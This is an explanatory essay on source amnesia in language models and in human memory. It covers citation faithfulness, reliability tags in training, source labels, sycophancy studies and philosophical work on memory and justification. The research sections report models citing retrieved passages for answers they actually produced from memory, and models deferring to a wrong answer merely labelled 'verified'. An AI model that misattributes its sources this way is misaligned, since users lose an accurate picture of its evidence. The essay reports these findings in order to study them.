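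Some agents open web pages without first finding them in a search. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, tracked where they got the addresses of the pages they tried to open. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7 per cent of the addresses were on websites that had not come up in its searches, compared with less than 5 per cent for most of the other systems. Many of these were standard sites for financial data, which a model could easily have learned in training. But addresses from memory failed significantly more often than those from search, either because they did not exist or the site blocked the agent.

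### An answer from the page or from memory

A working link to a page that supports the answer can still misrepresent where the answer came from. The model may have produced the answer from its weights and then cited a retrieved page that agrees with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The study added statements from a model's answers to other documents, including random ones. If the model then cited a random document merely because it contained the statement, this suggested that the model had the answer first and matched a document to it afterwards. The study tentatively concludes that post-rationalisation is common.

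Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They gave models questions with five retrieved passages and looked for a number, typically a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages. They then changed that number everywhere in the passages, usually by 18 to 40 years for a date, and asked again. If they had changed 1982 to 2005, a model that answered 2005 was using the passages, and one that still answered 1982 was using its memory. They discarded answers that gave both dates or neither.

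| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four larger models therefore cited a passage for nearly all the answers they gave from memory, about as often as for answers they took from the passages. A reader could not tell the two kinds of answer apart by looking for a citation.

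The exact rates depend on the test. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 4.6 per cent when dates were changed by only 2 to 5 years and rose to 16.3 per cent when they were changed by more than a century. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original date in a heading. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer gave both the date in the passage and the one from its memory, with a warning that the source looked wrong. The test also covers only numbers and fairly small open models, so the 15.7 per cent rate may not apply to today's leading chatbots.

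Abbas and colleagues used a program that tests whether one text follows from another to check whether the cited passages supported the answers. It did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. In ordinary use this check is bound to fail, because a model that picks a passage to match its answer will pick one that agrees. Here, however, the cited passages now contradicted the answers from memory, so the program was also missing plain differences in the numbers.

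A better signal came from comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. If a model is already confident of 1982 before it sees a passage, the passage changes that probability little. But this comparison mainly shows whether the model could have answered from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 claims without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Using this method to flag suspicious citations would have raised more false alarms than true ones.

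The difference may show more clearly inside the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples that a model could answer in only one way. They took a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could name a person or place in it without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name, so the model had to use its memory. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read. They then trained probes on the model's internal numbers to tell the two kinds of example apart.

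The best probes scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They also worked well on two outside sets of questions. Part of the score may come from the wording, because a classifier that saw only the text reached about 0.66. In a harder test, where the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated setting, the simpler of two probes fell to about 0.72 and the more complex one to 0.54, close to chance.

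The findings of Brink and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues are compatible. Abbas and colleagues found no useful signal in the output probabilities once the passages were present, but they did not look at the internal numbers. The probes were trained on cases with only one possible source. When both memory and passage could supply the answer, as is usual when a chatbot searches for something it has already learned, the probe attributed 87 per cent of answers to the passage. No independent record shows whether it was right.

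Even a perfect probe could show the user only that the claim about the compound came from the weights, not which training documents it came from.

### How this compares with human source amnesia

For some time, the right reminder might have helped the doctor recall the source she once knew, but no reminder can do this for the model because it never had a record of which document changed its weights.

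Models sometimes fail to retrieve facts they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested this by giving models the original text up to the missing fact, then asking about the fact in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, which Calderon and colleagues compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A better question might similarly help a model recover a reference. But the model would then have recovered a fact about the medical literature, that this paper reports this finding, whereas the doctor who recalls the page remembers something about her own past.

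Both the doctor and the model can work out a source from cues. According to the source-monitoring account, people, like models, have no stored label that identifies the source. *Memory Traces* (2024) acknowledges this but argues that models preserve the origin of information much less well than people do. A model may give a plausible year because most papers on the topic came out then, much as the doctor may name a journal that usually publishes such trials.

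But the doctor may still have cues from the occasion when she learned the fact, such as a faint image of a graph or a memory of where she was sitting. A model's cues are the claim, the wording of the question and the patterns in its training text. A model also tends to give a much more detailed answer. A person who has forgotten an article rarely supplies six authors and a page range, but a model can do so as easily as it writes anything else.

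The parallel is closer within a conversation, where a model does have a record. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, six models completed a list of word pairs, either copying the second word from the user or making one up. Later they had to identify which words were their own. They correctly identified the source of 66 per cent of the user's words but only 48 per cent of their own, and without feedback they attributed most of their own words to the user. People doing a similar task also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

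The model also has no episode of learning that it could forget. The nearest equivalent to the doctor's afternoon with the journal is a training step in which a program adjusted the weights slightly in response to the article and many unrelated texts. Engineers could look up the date of that step if they kept the logs, but the model made no judgement of the article that it could later recall. Whether a text's reliability affects how much a model learns from it is a separate question.

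The doctor's question also has one correct answer, because she got the claim from one article. The model's training data may have included the claim in the article, a press release, two reviews and a forum post. Each of these changed the weights by an amount that depended on earlier training, so it may be impossible to name one document that taught the model the claim. This is partly a difference of degree, since the doctor has heard from many people that smoking causes lung cancer and could not name one of them as her source either.

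The term "source amnesia" fits what a user sees. The model gives the fact but cannot identify where it came from, and it may offer a false source without hesitation. Schacter's patients similarly credited an invented fact to a newspaper. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* extends the term to a model that mixes medical facts with details from fiction. This error is closer to confusing two sources, and the answer is wrong in content as well as origin.

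The term "source amnesia" is misleading if it suggests that the model lost something a better model would have kept. A larger or better-trained model may have learned more references and may decline more often when it has none, but it still learns from a sum of gradients. Pressing it for a source may produce a better reference or only a more convincing one. The term fits better when a conversation grows too long and software replaces the early part with a summary, which may keep the claim about the compound but omit the name of the article. In that case, the model had access to the source earlier in the conversation and then lost it.

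## Do language models take account of how reliable a source is?

Forgetting a source does less harm if the reader weighed it properly at the time. The doctor might have given the claim about the compound an even chance of being true if she had read it in a drug company's brochure, and a nine in ten chance if she had read it in a careful trial in a good journal. If her confidence then stays the same, she can forget the document and still hold the claim about as firmly as its source deserved. People do this imperfectly. The students in Hovland and Weiss's study gave more weight to trusted articles at first, but the difference had nearly gone four weeks later. A reader who weighs a source on first reading also can't allow for problems that emerge later, as they did with COOPERATE, which was published in *The Lancet* when the journal had an excellent reputation.

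It is less clear whether a model in training takes account of how reliable its sources are at all, since the loss formula doesn't include who wrote a sentence. A false claim that conflicts with the rest of the training text may even change the weights more than a true one, because the model assigns it a lower probability. But if the text names a source before a claim, the name can affect how the weights change, and so what the model learns from the claim.

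### An experiment with two made-up sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Most of these people were referred to by an alias, a random string such as "xyz". Some training texts were questions and answers about a person, which might show, for example, that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions that linked an alias to a name, with a tag in front, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". There were two tags, both random strings that meant nothing to the model at the start.

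In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag paired xyz with Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. A definition with the unreliable tag might pair abc with Socrates, while the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom.

In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but gave it no questions about them. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, yet when tested on the new aliases, it answered more accurately about those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second,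 although nobody had designed the training to do that.

The model's loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, meaning it had learned to predict them about equally well. The difference appeared only when the model had to use the definitions to answer questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less consistent. The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time, and relied on them more as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the few false definitions with that tag than on the few true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions. The source's good record outweighed direct evidence against its claims, and a fraudulent article in a respected journal can mislead readers in the same way.

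The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. A very small model may not have learned that Socrates never lived in the United Kingdom, so it can't identify which definitions conflict with the answers. The effect also appeared in three other families of language model and in an image classifier.

The effect also depended on word order, and was clearest when the name came last in the definition. When the tag came after the alias and the name, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and absent on direct questions about who an alias was, probably because a tag at the end comes too late to influence how the model learns the name. If the same holds for ordinary text, a newspaper's name at the top of a story could affect what a model learns from it, but a reference placed after a claim would have less effect. When the name came before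 the alias, the model did badly with either tag, much as the models in Calderon and colleagues' study struggled with reversed questions.

When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on ordinary questions. But the model did even better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen in the first stage, than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained. If the model had learned to discount a bad source but not to favour a good one, it should have done equally well with the reliable and new tags. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

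### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One involves gradients. If the gradient for a definition points the same way as the gradient for a related question, a training step on the definition also improves the model's answer. The usual measure of this is

alignment = (definition gradient · question gradient) / (length of definition gradient × length of question gradient)

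which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first stage may have left the weights in a position where definitions with the reliable tag are better aligned with questions about the same alias. The researchers measured the alignment for aliases that the model had not yet trained on, and found that it was indeed higher with the reliable tag.

Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of text encourages alignment. As expected, the effect of the tags weakened as the batches grew, and it almost vanished when each step used nearly the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on everything else in those runs, so reduced alignment may not be why the effect weakened.

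The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to use only those with the reliable tag. If it checked the tag each time it answered a question, the tag should leave a trace in its internal numbers. The researchers looked for this trace with a probe, the same kind of classifier that later detected recency in *Fresh in memory*. In the main version of the experiment, the probe could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried.

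This is close to the ideal case of the doctor who weighs a source and then forgets it. The tag had affected how much the model used a definition, but the model seemed to have kept no record of the tag. The evidence is weak, though, because the probe also failed to tell whether an alias had been given a definition at all, even though the definitions clearly affected the model's answers. When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded, so some record of the source survived in that version.

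A simpler description is that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description illuminating but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the result, because nothing in the training required the model to apply those meanings to new definitions.

This early study used small models and artificial data. Its "reliable" source was one that agreed with the rest of the training text, which is different from being true. The researchers warn that a popular conspiracy theory could make the sources that repeat it look reliable. By the same standard, COOPERATE would have looked reliable once enough reviews had repeated its finding. In later experiments that used synthetic documents to implant false beliefs in models, the apparent credibility of the documents made little difference.

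### Pretraining with web addresses

Most pretraining text has no tag. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pages about Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. Some are biographies and others are jokes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore"), but ordinary pretraining presents them all as plain text. An easy remedy is to put each page's web address before its text.

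Gao and colleagues did this for the first 90 per cent of training, using short addresses such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the addresses out of the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. They trained the model to predict the words of each document but not its address. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained in this way on 160 billion tokens, did as well on ten standard tests as one trained on 240 billion tokens without addresses.

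*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a larger reduction in training data. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the results of ordinary training on 100 billion. But this gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without the examples, the average scores were nearly the same (46.9 with addresses and 46.7 without). Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the improvement that Gao and colleagues found with their two-phase method, possibly because they used different training text and tests.

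The models might learn faster because they come to rely more on good websites. To test whether an address's meaning matters, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every page from a site. The average score stayed at 56.7, so the benefit did not depend on recognisable names such as Wikipedia. A model could still learn which strings mark reliable sites, because the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were random strings too. But short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well (56.6), and they contain no information about who wrote a page. The most likely explanation is that addresses help mainly by grouping similar documents. Gao and colleagues leave open whether models also learn to favour the more useful groups.

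Fan and colleagues also gave the model a classifier's score, from 0 to 5, for how educational each document was. The scores did not speed up training, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the benefit of the addresses. However, the scores did not directly measure reliability, since a page can be educational in style and still be wrong.

A model that has learned to group documents can imitate whichever group the prompt indicates. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions, their model got 60.9 per cent right, compared with 53.6 per cent when they used the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Fan and colleagues had a model continue the words "Paris is known for". It listed medical discoveries, several of them wrongly credited to Paris, when given the address of a medical news site, and mentioned nightlife and cinema when given Reddit's.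 These models had learned what each kind of site tends to publish, but a model can learn that without giving 4chan's claims any less weight when the prompt contains no address.

Web addresses can also help a model learn where a claim applies. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model that has read about both may give everyone the American answer. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles labelled with their address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions, each for two countries, and counted how often the model preferred the answer that suited each country. When the prompt named the country, a model with 3 billion weights did so for 24.1 per cent of the questions if it had trained with the labels and 21.4 per cent if it had not. In a separate test of how well smaller models predicted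 news text, the address alone provided most of the benefit, perhaps because many addresses contain a country code. Matching a claim to a country does not require a model to judge whether Australian newspapers are more accurate than American ones.

### Unreliable sources in the context

A model has a much easier task when the source is named in its context. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how well models use source information provided this way. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know about them. They had GPT-4o write documents about these inventions in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each document with a matching source. They prompted the models to disregard sources they could not trust.

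| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a claim found only in an unreliable source | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Failing to give the reliable source's answer when two sources disagree | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Including an unreliable source's claim in a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

The ranges cover different combinations of sources. Reddit misled the models most easily, and Ahdritz and Kleiman included it only in the tests with two sources.

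When asked, all the models could say which sources were better. They often used this knowledge when a reliable source contradicted an unreliable one. But when the only relevant document was fan fiction or an anonymous rant, GPT-4o and o3 almost always repeated its claim instead of answering that they didn't know.

Even a model that identifies a source as unreliable may still use it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source. Its draft summary mentioned grants in general terms, but the final version named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story. Reasoning before answering helped most when sources disagreed. In summaries, o3 usually did worse than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

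### Sources with a stated record

Newer models respond to how reliable a source appears. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 along with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong option was right, and stated how often the source of the claim had been correct before. The better the source's record, the more often the models switched to its answer. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that switched chose the source's answer more often than the user's. Switching can be reasonable here, since a sensible person might also defer to a source that is nearly always right.

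Some models that resist bad claims may just be slow to change any answer. Shapira and colleagues ran a further comparison in which the model had a chance to correct its own error in half of the questions. When the user's suggestion was an unsupported opinion, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 was far harder to mislead, but it was only slightly more likely to adopt a suggestion from a trustworthy source.

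Language models can defer to a claim merely because it is labelled as verified, a label anyone can add. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a sentence to trivia questions stating that "according to the verified source" a wrong answer was correct. They did not identify the source or explain how it had been verified. Seven of the eight models tested, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, then abandoned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had originally got right. In the five open models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer had the least effect and the "verified" version had the most.

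Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, worked out how far a model ought to move. Suppose a question has four options, and a source picks the right one with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. If option A is right, the source names it with probability r. If A is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A should be multiplied by the first probability divided by the second, which gives

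change in log-odds of A = log(3r / (1 − r))

If a source that is right 95 per cent of the time names A, that should multiply the odds on A by 57. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time does no better than chance, so its opinion should not change the odds. One that is right only 5 per cent of the time does worse than chance, so if it names A, the odds on A should fall to about a sixth of what they were.

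The researchers compared two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, with this standard. Both models moved towards the source's answer even when the prompt put the source's accuracy at 25 per cent or zero. They moved further for better sources, but not by enough. Between a stated accuracy of 5 and 95 per cent, the change in log-odds should have risen by 5.89, but it rose by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

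In other tests, the prompt attributed an answer to a source without giving a figure for the source's accuracy. When the answer was attributed to the user's dog, the answer's log-odds rose by at least 2 on average, enough to raise its probability from 50 per cent to about 88 per cent. When the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average rise was about 0.44, enough to raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 61 per cent. Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced its influence but did not remove it.

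The same models moved away from an answer when told that a professor thought it was wrong. They could therefore use something like a rebutting defeater (evidence that a claim is false), but they handled undercutting defeaters (evidence that the support for a claim is unreliable) badly. They may also handle retraction notices badly, since a retraction often undercuts a paper's claims without showing that they are false.

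Guo and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for following suggestions during training is partly responsible. They trained a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. They could not check whether this had happened to Qwen and Gemma because they had no access to versions of those models saved earlier in training. Larger models may behave differently. Shapira and colleagues tested much larger ones but did not measure them against Bayes' rule.

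### Source labels on retrieved passages

Search tools tend to return a passage with a few labels, such as an address and a date, and rarely include a sentence about the source's past accuracy. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested what models do with such labels. They gave models retrieved facts, each with the dates between which it was valid, a confidence score, any known disagreements and a provenance record. The provenance record contained the source's address, the extraction date and the number of times the fact had been verified.

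They then examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. GPT-4.1-mini referred to the dates in 50 per cent of its responses and to the confidence scores in 14 per cent, but never to provenance. When told to use the labels and to cite provenance for every claim, it referred to confidence scores in 70 per cent of responses but to provenance in only 3 per cent. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, also largely ignored provenance.

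Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the cause. A model often has to compare dates to predict the next word of a news story, but it rarely has to judge whether a source is reliable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the SMeL Test could rank sources, and Shapira and colleagues' models responded strongly to a source's record. In those studies, however, the prompt either warned the models about bad sources or described the source in a plain sentence. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, the source was one field among several. The questions also mostly tested dates, recall and multi-step reasoning, so judging the source would seldom have changed the answer.

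A model may also use a label without mentioning it. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, adding the provenance records raised accuracy by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attribute about 60 per cent of this gain to the source information and the rest to removing an unhelpful identification number. They suggest that a familiar source name makes a model less likely to decline to answer. If so, the name led the model to answer more often but did not help it decide which claim to believe.

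Telling a model to use labels can even make its answers worse. One model was asked which team the American football player Peyton Manning played for as of 2012. It had one record for the Indianapolis Colts, valid from 2010, and another for the Denver Broncos, valid from 2012. It had been told to weigh claims by their confidence scores, so it wrongly chose the Colts, whose record had the higher score. On date-dependent questions like this one, the instruction to use the labels lowered accuracy by 0.192. Zerhoudi and colleagues therefore advise developers to attach only the labels a task needs.

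## Is a belief still justified once its source is forgotten?

The doctor no longer remembers why she believes that the compound protects the kidneys, and most people have forgotten how they learned most of what they know. If forgetting a source always removed the justification for a belief, people would be justified in believing very little.

### Sally and the two newspapers

In 1999 the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated the problem of forgotten evidence with two cases. In one, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no other evidence either way. The other case is the same except that she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Goldman thinks Sally's belief is justified in the first case but not in the second.

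Sally's present state of mind is the same in both cases. She is equally confident, and she thinks she learned most of what she remembers in a proper way. The only difference is an event she can't remember. Goldman meant this as a problem for internalism, the view that a person's mental life determines whether her beliefs are justified. He meant it especially for internalists who count only her present state of mind. Externalists, including Goldman, think that facts outside her mind can matter too, such as how reliable her source was.

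Most philosophers agree that Sally is justified if she read the *Times*, but they disagree about whether she kept her original justification or lost it and gained a new one. Their answer tends to decide what they think about the tabloid. If the justification comes from the *Times* article, the tabloid reader has nothing similar, but if it comes from something in Sally's mind today, the tabloid reader has it too.

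### What preservationists claim

Preservationists think that Sally has kept her original justification. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, states their view precisely. Let p be any claim, t1 an earlier time and t2 a later one:

If a person forms a justified belief and keeps it in memory, the belief is still prima facie justified later.

"Prima facie" means that the justification is good enough unless Sally has a defeater. Her belief has this justification if it was justified when she formed it and has stayed in memory, even if she doesn't remember that the *Times* was her source and isn't thinking about broccoli.

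The definition doesn't settle the tabloid case. Sally's belief was not justified at t1, so the condition isn't met, but she could still be justified in some other way. To rule that out, a philosopher also needs anti-generativism, the thesis that memory can't create justification. On this view, any justification a person has through memory must originally have come from somewhere else, such as perception, reasoning or testimony.

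Many philosophers accept both theses, and calling both "preservationism" has caused confusion. But the two theses are independent. Someone could think that memory always keeps the justification it receives and sometimes adds more, or that it never adds any and often loses what it receives. According to Frise, critics of "preservationism" were usually attacking anti-generativism or a related thesis, so the view defined above had gone unchallenged for more than forty years.

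Jennifer Lackey has argued against anti-generativism with cases in which people remember things they had not noticed. Suppose a man walks past a shop without paying attention to it. That evening someone asks whether it was open, and he remembers that the shutters were down. His belief is new and seems justified, so memory appears to have justified it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Bernecker replies that seeing the shutters had already given the man a good reason to believe they were down, and memory only led him to form the belief.

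### Why memory might preserve justification

The philosopher Tyler Burge defended preservationism by arguing that reasoning in several steps relies on memory. Suppose the doctor needs to prescribe 2 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight each day, in four doses, to a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. She multiplies 2 by 70 to get 140, then divides by 4 to get 35. While dividing, she relies on memory for the 140. If she stopped being justified in believing that figure as soon as she stopped thinking about how she got it, she could never justify the final answer. Checking the multiplication again wouldn't help, because she would have to remember the result of the check.

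Burge also distinguishes between using memory and reasoning about it. The doctor's calculation includes the number 140, but not the claim that she remembers getting 140 or that her memory is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his long opposition to theories that require people to be able to show that their beliefs are warranted. ("Warrant" is Burge's broader term for justification and includes grounds that a person can't state.) Matthen's *Is Memory Preservation?* quotes Burge as writing that inference presupposes that an earlier step can be "reinvoked with unchanged warrant".

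Burge applies this to memory in general, including beliefs that people keep for years without using them in an argument. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, doubts that his conclusion follows. The doctor must still be justified in believing the figure of 140 when she divides it, but her justification needn't be the original one. For example, a mathematician who proved a theorem last week may have forgotten the proof. She can still believe the theorem because she remembers proving it, which is a different reason from the proof itself.

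McGrath also compares memory with testimony. Burge thinks a person can be entitled to believe what someone tells her even if the speaker had no good grounds for it. McGrath suggests treating a person's earlier self the same way. Sally would then be entitled to her belief even if her earlier self got it from a tabloid, although she would not know that broccoli is healthy.

Goldman explains his verdicts with process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that formed or kept it tends to produce true beliefs. Memory starts from beliefs a person already has, so he requires it only to be conditionally reliable, meaning that if the beliefs that enter it are true, those that come out are usually true. If a justified belief enters such a process, the belief that comes out is also justified.

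Even a reliable memory can't make up for a bad source. Suppose that 90 per cent of the claims in the newspaper's science pages are true, but only 40 per cent of the tabloid's health claims, and that true beliefs from either source have a 98 per cent chance of staying true in memory. Then about 88 per cent of the beliefs that people retain from the newspaper will be true (0.90 × 0.98), but only about 39 per cent of those from the tabloid (0.40 × 0.98).

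This explanation fits Goldman's verdicts well, but it may not persuade someone who doubts them. Frise points out that Goldman finds preservationism more obvious than reliabilism and uses it to argue for reliabilism. A philosopher who thinks the tabloid reader is justified could treat the same cases as evidence against Goldman's theory.

Thomas Senor argues more simply that memory's job is to preserve a belief along with whatever justification it had, and that a belief can't become justified just by being remembered. David Owens agrees that memory preserves justification, and thinks a retained belief is at least as well justified as it was at the start. Michael Huemer thinks it is less justified, because the longer a belief stays in memory, the more chances there are for error. Others point out that forgetting very strong evidence ought to make some difference. Goldman has suggested that justification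 may decline over time without ever disappearing. If so, the doctor can still reasonably believe that the compound works, but she should perhaps be less sure than when she read the article.

### Views on which only the present counts

Preservationism is a historical theory of justification because it allows the past to matter directly. On this view, Sally is justified now partly because she was justified last year. On a time-slice theory, only her present state matters directly. The past can still matter indirectly, for instance by leaving her with a clear memory of the article, but then the memory she has now justifies her belief.

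Time-slice theories are simpler, and they fit the intuition that two people who are exactly alike now should be equally justified. It seems odd that an event neither of them remembers could make one more justified than the other. Internalists are more likely than externalists to accept a time-slice theory, but some internalists accept a historical theory, in which a person's past mental life also matters.

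Thomas Kelly argues against time-slice theories with a case about two diners who each want to leave a 20 per cent tip. One has a bill of $15.50, works out that 10 per cent is $1.55 and doubles it to get $3.10. The other has a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake and also gets $3.10. Both forget the amount of the bill as they finish, so their minds are now alike in every relevant way. Kelly thinks only the diner who calculated correctly is justified in believing her answer. If he is right, a time-slice theory can't explain the difference.

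A defender of time-slice theories can reply that both diners are justified, because each seems to remember having worked it out. This reply rests on a general idea developed by John Pollock: a person who seems to remember something is prima facie justified in believing it, much as someone who sees what looks like a red wall is prima facie justified in believing that it is red. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman use this idea to defend internalism against Goldman. They argue that when Sally thinks about broccoli, her vivid sense of remembering that it is healthy supports her belief, whether she read the *Times* or the tabloid.

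Conee and Feldman add that Sally probably has other support today, since many people know that broccoli is healthy. This wouldn't help with a belief about a compound that few people have heard of. They also suggest that a person can rely on her general record of forming accurate beliefs. Dogramaci objects in *Forget and Forgive* that this is circular, because the person has to rely on memory to know her record.

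A more serious difficulty is that people often use what they remember without any feeling of remembering it. The doctor may write a prescription without recalling anything about the compound. She also has thousands of beliefs she isn't thinking about at any given moment, and she presumably doesn't lose her justification for them when she falls asleep. Philosophers call this the problem of stored beliefs.

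Conee and Feldman suggest that a stored belief can still be justified after its source is forgotten, because the person is disposed to recall it as something she knows. McGrath replies that being disposed to have evidence is different from having it. A woman may have forgotten her childhood telephone number but recognise it immediately if someone reads it out. Before she hears it, she isn't justified in believing that this was her number, even though she is disposed to have a clear feeling of remembering it.

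A person may still need some sense of where a belief comes from for it to be justified. Egeland (2020), in *Against overconfidence*, imagines Robert, whose memory is extremely reliable but never gives him any sense that he is remembering. When a friend asks when Goethe died, Robert correctly answers "22 March 1832". He is certain but has no idea why, and as far as he can tell he might be guessing. Egeland argues that Robert's belief is unjustified, however reliable his memory is, because nothing he can find by reflection supports it.

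If Egeland is right, a good origin and a reliable memory aren't enough to justify a belief, and both reliabilism and preservationism are false. The doctor is in a better position than Robert if she at least seems to remember that the compound works. But applying this requirement strictly could leave many ordinary beliefs unjustified, since much of what people remember comes with no distinctive feeling.

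### Keeping a belief without a reason to drop it

According to epistemic conservatism, a person who already believes something is prima facie justified in continuing to believe it, even without a feeling of remembering. Gilbert Harman, an early defender, stressed how little evidence people can store. Someone who tried to keep the evidence for all her beliefs would clutter her mind with details she would rarely need. It is more sensible to keep the conclusions and give one up only when there is a reason to.

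McGrath defends conservatism with an example from Roman history. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War, and you believed him when you should have known better. The claim is false, because Hannibal died before that war began. Years later you have forgotten the conversation but still have the belief, along with others about Carthage that you learned from good books. McGrath argues that it is now rational for you to keep the Hannibal belief. From your present point of view, you have no more reason to drop it than any of the others, and it would be absurd to drop them all.

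Critics may reply that you are blameless but not rational. A gambler who has never learned any probability may sincerely think red is due after a run of black. We can't blame him, but his reasoning is still bad. McGrath answers that keeping the Hannibal belief is the right response to everything you now have to go on, not merely an excusable mistake.

Owens accepts part of each side by distinguishing the rationality of a belief, which depends on its history, from the rationality of the person, which depends on her current situation. On this account, the Hannibal belief is irrational, but you are rational to keep it. McGrath rejects the distinction because he thinks that only people can be rational, and that calling a belief rational means that someone is rational in holding it.

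Conservatism also has a problem with the gambler, who had no good reason to start believing that red is due but, once he believes it, seems to be justified in continuing by the belief itself. McGrath avoids this result by broadening what counts as a defeater. The gambler still remembers his reasoning and, with ordinary intelligence, could see what is wrong with it, which is enough to defeat his justification even if he never notices the mistake. In the Hannibal case, you have forgotten the conversation, so you no longer have the information you would need to see your mistake.

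McGrath limits this to flaws that a person could find with ordinary abilities. The logician Gottlob Frege accepted an axiom that led to a contradiction, as Bertrand Russell later showed. Frege's own beliefs contained everything needed to derive the contradiction, but it took Russell's brilliance to do so. McGrath thinks Frege was rational to accept the axiom until Russell told him about the problem. Much of McGrath's answer depends on the boundary between ordinary ability and brilliance, which he admits is vague.

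Conservatism may also give people too much justification. If the doctor still remembers the article, her belief would be justified both by the article's evidence and by the fact that she already holds it. It would be strange if holding the belief made it better justified than the evidence alone does. McGrath replies that two sources of justification needn't justify a belief more strongly than one. The second source may only make her belief harder to defeat, because she would still have some justification if she lost the evidence.

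### Forgetting a reason to doubt

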